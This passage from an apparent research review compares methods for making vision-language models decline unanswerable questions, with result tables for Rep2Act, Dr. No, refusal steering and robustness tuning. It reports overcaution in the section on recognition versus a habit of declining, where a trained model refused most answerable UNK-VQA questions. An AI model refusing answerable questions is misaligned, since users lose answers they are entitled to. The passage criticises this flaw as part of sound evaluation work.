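| Test | Ordinary training | Fixed version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered questions and images | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
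| Altered images | 73.4 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Altered text | 72.2 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| Both altered | 62.3 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| Unusual questions, LLaVA-Bench in-the-wild | 51.6 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| Unusual questions, LLaVA-Bench Wilder | 156.9 | 166.1 | 168.8 |
| Unusual questions, WildVision-Bench | 60.0 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

The fixed version gained 0.8 to 2.1 points on altered inputs but lost 1.7 on unaltered ones. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks barely changed. Training took about 20% longer. The method reduced the measured distance between the representations of original and altered inputs by about 30%, but the scores improved much less.

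None of these tests measured abstention, and the objective might even make abstention harder. If the training answers are the same for clear and blurred images, the model may learn to discard information about blur, which it would need to report that an image is unreadable.

### Comparing the remedies

The table also includes Rep2Act, He and Chen's method for making a model choose between answering and declining before it writes a reply. The studies used different models and questions, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

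| Method | Fewer forced answers | More false refusals | Loss of general ability | Transfer to unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence instruction | Refusals up 19 to 45 points | No matching answerable questions | Not tested | Only MoHoBench |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Refusals up 60 to 74 points | None on image descriptions, no matching questions | No clear change on MMMU | New images from MoHoBench |
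| Refusal direction | Refusals up 1 to 15 points | None on image descriptions, no matching questions | No clear change on MMMU | Works with different instructions, other benchmarks not tested |
| Dr. No | UNK-VQA: up 17 points | Correct answers down 6 points | No separate test | Two image benchmarks with different settings, new features for text |
| Rep2Act (3B) | VAD-R: up 73 points | Up 13 points | Less than one point | Weak on two other benchmarks |
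| Bottleneck tuning | Not measured | Not measured | Little change on general benchmarks | Small gains on most altered or unusual inputs |

The small changes on MMMU may not hold for other training data, since fine-tuning on MMOOC lowered MMStar scores by about two to five points.

### Recognition or a habit of declining?

A model that can detect missing evidence should decline many more unanswerable questions than answerable ones, including on unfamiliar benchmarks. Rep2Act offers the clearest test because He and Chen evaluated the same trained model on three benchmarks with both kinds of question. The approximate rates below are calculated from their published averages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before and after training.

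| Benchmark | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-R, used in training | 0% → 13% | 13% → 86% |
| TUBench | 4% → 10% | 9% → 22% |
| UNK-VQA | 13% → 72% | 19% → 79% |

On VAD-R, the model clearly learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. On TUBench, it still answered most of the unanswerable ones. On UNK-VQA, it declined most questions of both kinds, and its refusal rates for the two kinds differed by about seven points, compared with six before training. He and Chen describe these results as effective generalisation because the share of correct decisions rose. But declining every question in UNK-VQA would also have raised that share.

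Other remedies show the same weakness or can't be tested for it. The rejection prompt made GPT-4o mini reject most real ECGs. MMMC has no questions with true premises, so it can't be used to check whether its remedies make models object needlessly.

Checking the reason a model gives for refusing only partly replaces testing it on answerable questions. He and Chen also checked whether replies contained a right answer or a valid explanation of what was missing. One method used a classifier to detect unanswerable questions, then began the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and let the original model finish the sentence. It correctly decided whether to answer or refuse 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had correct content, compared with 30.0% for the original model. A judge that only checked whether a refusal mentioned missing evidence could have accepted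 many of its false explanations.
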